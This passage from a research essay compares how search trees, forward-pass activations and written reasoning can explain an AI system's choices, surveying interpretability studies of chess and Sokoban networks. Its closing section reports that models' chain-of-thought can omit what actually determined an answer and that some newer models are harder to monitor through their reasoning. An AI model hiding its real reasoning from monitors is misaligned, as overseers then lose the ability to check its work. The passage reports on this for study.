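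Some newer experiments have better measures but still lack a group without explanations. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) compared explanations from fixed templates with explanations from a language model. It paid its 131 participants a bonus of up to £5 based on the quality of the plan they reached, which rewards results instead of opinions. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), 130 people compared shorter and longer explanations of the same meeting schedule. These designs can help a developer choose between two explanations, but they can't show whether either is better than none.

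### Investigators from outside

The people who searched for faults in these experiments had not built the agent, so they were closer to outside investigators than the five developers in the original Tug of War case study were. But they were students and game players working in sessions of about two hours, after a tutorial from the research team. Khanna and colleagues also told their participants in advance that the agent would lose. An accident investigator may not know whether the system was at fault, and would have to defend any conclusion against the company that made the system.

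Dodge and colleagues leave open whether their review procedure is rigorous enough for investigating catastrophic failures, which would take many hours. Their results and those of Khanna and colleagues come from one research group and one agent with a shallow, regular tree. MCTS trees are less regular and probably harder to read. There is even less evidence about candidate archives, since the study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve had no comparison group.

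A more realistic test would give professional investigators a set of decisions, only some of them faulty. All three groups of investigators would get the replay. The second group would also get the saved tree, and the third would also be allowed to rerun the agent. The researchers would count how many faults each group diagnosed correctly and how many sound decisions it wrongly judged faulty.

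## How opaque a single forward pass is

A saved forward pass can be a more complete record than a saved search tree, because a forward pass doesn't prune branches or overwrite results that an investigator might need later. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a policy network from Lc0 with 15 layers, each of which describes every one of the 64 squares with 768 numbers. That makes about 737,000 values per position, and another 1.5 million numbers control how much information passes between pairs of squares. All of this fits in about 9 megabytes. It doesn't have to be stored, because anyone with the position and the network's weights can recompute the same values, apart from small rounding differences.

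People can't read the entries in this log. A node in a chess tree is a position that a player can set up on a board, whereas an entry here might be the value 0.37 in slot 412 for square h7 after layer 9, and no key gives its meaning. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such numbers represent and which of them affect the choice.

### Strong play without a tree

Networks can now play chess well without any search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in 10 million online games. They trained a network with 270 million parameters on the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. In blitz, a fast form of chess, the network reached a rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess.

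They also ran a tournament between programs, with and without search:

| Network | Rating without search | Rating with 400 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2,299 | not tested |
| AlphaZero's policy network | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Lc0's policy network | 2,292 | 2,858 |

Ruoss and colleagues describe their network's play against people as grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) uses "master" instead, because the same network rates 2,895 in one pool of opponents and 2,299 in another, and nobody has tested such networks in slow games. By either description, the network plays far better than most people, and it produces no search tree.

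The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues runs once for each legal move and estimates the chance of winning after it. This leaves a short list of scored moves, which shows that one move is rated below another but not what goes wrong after the weaker move, because the network never generates the opponent's replies.

### Human concepts and new ones

In an early study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained simple predictors, called probes, to recover human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. The concepts ranged from a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to a full evaluation of the position. The probes recovered many concepts more accurately from the network's inner layers than from its input, which suggests that the network computes something close to them.

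McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's evaluations from sets of concepts. Early in training, the number and value of the pieces mattered most. King safety and mobility became important only later. But they warn that probing shows correlation, not causation.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't already have in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They used AlphaZero's network and search tree to find directions in its activations that might lead to a plan. They kept the directions that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from. Then they showed example positions to four top grandmasters, who found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions than before.

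Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the study had four players and a before-and-after comparison. The grandmasters learned from examples because a concept in this method is a list of numbers with no description. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with the rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1. Schut and colleagues explain the move as a way to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, and they support this with lines from its search tree, which helped make the network's idea understandable.

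### Looking ahead within one pass

Jenner and colleagues went beyond probing by changing the activations and watching what happened to the choice. They wanted to know whether Lc0's policy network considers future moves within a single forward pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. Their main method, activation patching, relies on the fact that a forward pass can be stored and replayed:

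1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the correct move.
2. Change one detail of the board, such as removing a piece, so that the correct move no longer works. Run the network again and store its activations.
3. Return to the original puzzle, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. Let the network finish, and measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

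The square where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 had an average effect large enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect that would cut 50% only to about 37%.

They then found a component that carries information from this future square back to the square of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less. A probe could also predict the player's next move after the reply with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the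 network, so the probe wasn't computing the answer by itself.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, but only in difficult puzzles with one winning line. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines, which we would need to know to explain why it chose move A rather than move B. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles in which the network gave two moves, A and B, a probability of about one half each. Disturbing the square where B's line would continue after the opponent's reply often made the network more likely to choose A, and vice versa. The continuation of B therefore counted in B's favour, even though it never appeared in the network's output.

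Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven plies ahead, though they were faint at that distance. The experiments could not distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For an explanation, this distinction may matter less than whether the continuation affected the choice, which it did here.

### Correct answers that the network overrides

Finding look-ahead in a network doesn't mean the look-ahead decides the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the logit lens to the same Lc0 network. This method feeds the activations from an intermediate layer directly into the part of the network that outputs move probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. This shows which move the network would play if it stopped at that layer.

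In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first in an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The look-ahead worked much as it did in solved puzzles. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles led to checkmate, so the network often passed over a forced win.

The forgotten solutions usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on stopping the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 it had previously solved.

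Someone who found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move. A faithful explanation of why the network chose this quiet move over the checkmate has to include the preference for safety that outweighed it. Sandmann and colleagues show that this preference is a major cause, but they don't explain precisely how the network implements it.

Search usually corrects the mistake. When the researchers ran the kind of search that produces Lc0's training data, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. A saved tree would contain the winning line and the reason for playing it. Miłosz and colleagues found that a stronger Lc0 network, without search, ranked the correct move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

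### Reading a plan in Sokoban

The most readable plans so far come from a simpler game, Sokoban. An agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error. The network has no separate search or model of the game, but it runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps some memory between moves. A complete log would have to include that memory.

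Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers then tried to make the agent choose the longer of two routes by adding the probes' learned vectors to its activations. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90% to 99% of tests for the agent's own route and 56% to 81% for a box's route. Adding random vectors worked in at most 34%.

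In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan in a network of the same design without using probes. The network stores its values in 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In some channels, a high number means roughly "push the box right from here". The researchers identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. They couldn't label 21 of those 37, so part of the network remains unexplained.

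The researchers could also trace how the network chooses between two routes. In one level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appear in the channels at first, but each direction suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. The weights for "down" are slightly stronger than those for "right", which breaks the tie. When the researchers cut the connections behind this suppression, both routes stayed active.

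So the network goes down first because of a small bias in its weights, not because of anything in the puzzle. Its preference for short routes is also mechanical, because the plan grows a few squares at a time from both ends and a shorter route usually connects first. "Because it is shorter" is a fair description of the choice, but the channels don't contain a comparison of lengths.

### Three candidate moves in chess

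Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, come closest to answering a contrastive question from a single forward pass in chess. They trained extra components to imitate each layer of a newer Lc0 network with only a few units active at a time. These units, called features, are easier to interpret than the original neurons. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature or neuron responded to the same kind of situation. The two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, and single neurons averaged 2.05.

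In their main example, White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network slightly prefers to capture a knight on g7 with a pawn. Its raw scores for the two moves are 2.04 and 2.26, and it turns scores into probabilities so that

P(A) / P(B) = e^(score of A − score of B)

If A is the pawn capture and B is the checkmate, the ratio is e^0.22, or about 1.25. To answer "why A rather than B?", the researchers have to find out what produced the 0.22 difference.

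One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. It is active on g7 but not on h7, and the checkmate works because the rook doesn't defend h7. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activation to h7, the probability of the checkmate fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, so the network was evidently using the fact that the rook didn't defend that square.

The reason it didn't choose the checkmate was stranger. Removing White's own pawn from g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate, made the network almost certain to play it. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detects it had nearly the same effect:

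| Move | Original position | Pawn removed | Pawn feature switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the pawn made the network give too much weight to defence, but their evidence for this last step is weaker. Changing the features that supposedly link the pawn to the choice moved the probabilities by only two to four percentage points, while switching off the pawn feature raised the checkmate's probability by about 62. Most of the route from pawn to decision is still unknown. Anyone could also have discovered the pawn's importance without looking inside the network, by removing the pawn from the board and running the network again.

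The labels are uncertain too. For example, one feature was labelled as marking squares where White's queen or rook could give checkmate, but it matched that description in only 64.5% of the cases checked. Some features had no clear meaning, and automatic labelling with language models worked poorly.

### The tree and the forward pass compared

Suppose the network from the earlier three-move example plays without search. It gives A a probability of 0.50 and B 0.45, so it plays A, just as the search did. Both systems have a record that someone could use to answer "why A rather than B?":

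| Test | Search tree | Log of the forward pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | The visit counts determine the move | The stored values determine the move, but people may label them wrongly |
| Complete | It holds only the replies that the search examined | It holds everything the network computed from the position |
| Usable | A player can follow the lines after A and B | Specialists have to find the relevant values and test them |

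The log of activations fully records what produced the choice, but it may contain nothing about what would happen after move B. If the network rejected B because of a general pattern, its activations may not represent any reply to B. The search tree may show that B loses a bishop, but it doesn't explain the leaf evaluations.

The search tree's clearest advantage over a forward pass is that its nodes are already labelled, unless they are lists of numbers like MuZero's. With a forward pass, researchers have to work out what a value means and then change it to see whether the choice changes. They have done this well for a few networks and positions, but nobody can yet do it on demand for every decision a network makes.

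### Playing out the alternative

A system that doesn't search can still explain why it chose move A over move B if someone has a simulator. In chess, the simulator can play one game from A and another from B, with the policy network choosing all the later moves for both sides. If the system loses a bishop only in the game from B, the user gets a concrete answer without having to understand the network. If chance affects the outcome, the simulator can repeat both games many times and report averages.

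But both games are played after the decision, and the network may not have computed anything like them when it chose A. If B loses the bishop on move 20, that is well beyond the seven plies at which Cruz found faint traces of look-ahead. The result for B may also be wrong, because the network plays both sides and can miss the same good move in both roles. The rules of chess at least make the simulator exact, whereas a traffic simulator would add its own errors.

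Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten puzzles show that such an answer can miss the real reason. Lc0 has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of these puzzles, that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network played. The researchers had also kept only puzzles in which the network would probably find the player's later moves once the correct first move had been played. Playing out B would therefore usually show that B wins. The user would learn that A was a mistake, but not that a preference for safe moves had caused it.

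### Written reasoning

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is a third kind of record. It is easy to read, but it may leave out what determined the answer, as Chen and colleagues' experiments with four-in-a-row showed. Researchers test whether it does by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or planting hints, and *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. In one of the studies it summarizes, models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the test used only one kind of hint. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, meaning that its written reasoning is less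 useful for checking what the model is doing. The range of tasks it can complete without writing any reasoning has also "greatly expanded", so it can do more of its work inside forward passes. Google DeepMind likewise calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although it says the reasoning is still legible and informative. Outsiders may also not see the full text. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives users of its o-series and GPT-5.5 models only summaries, while Anthropic can return the raw reasoning, a summary or neither.
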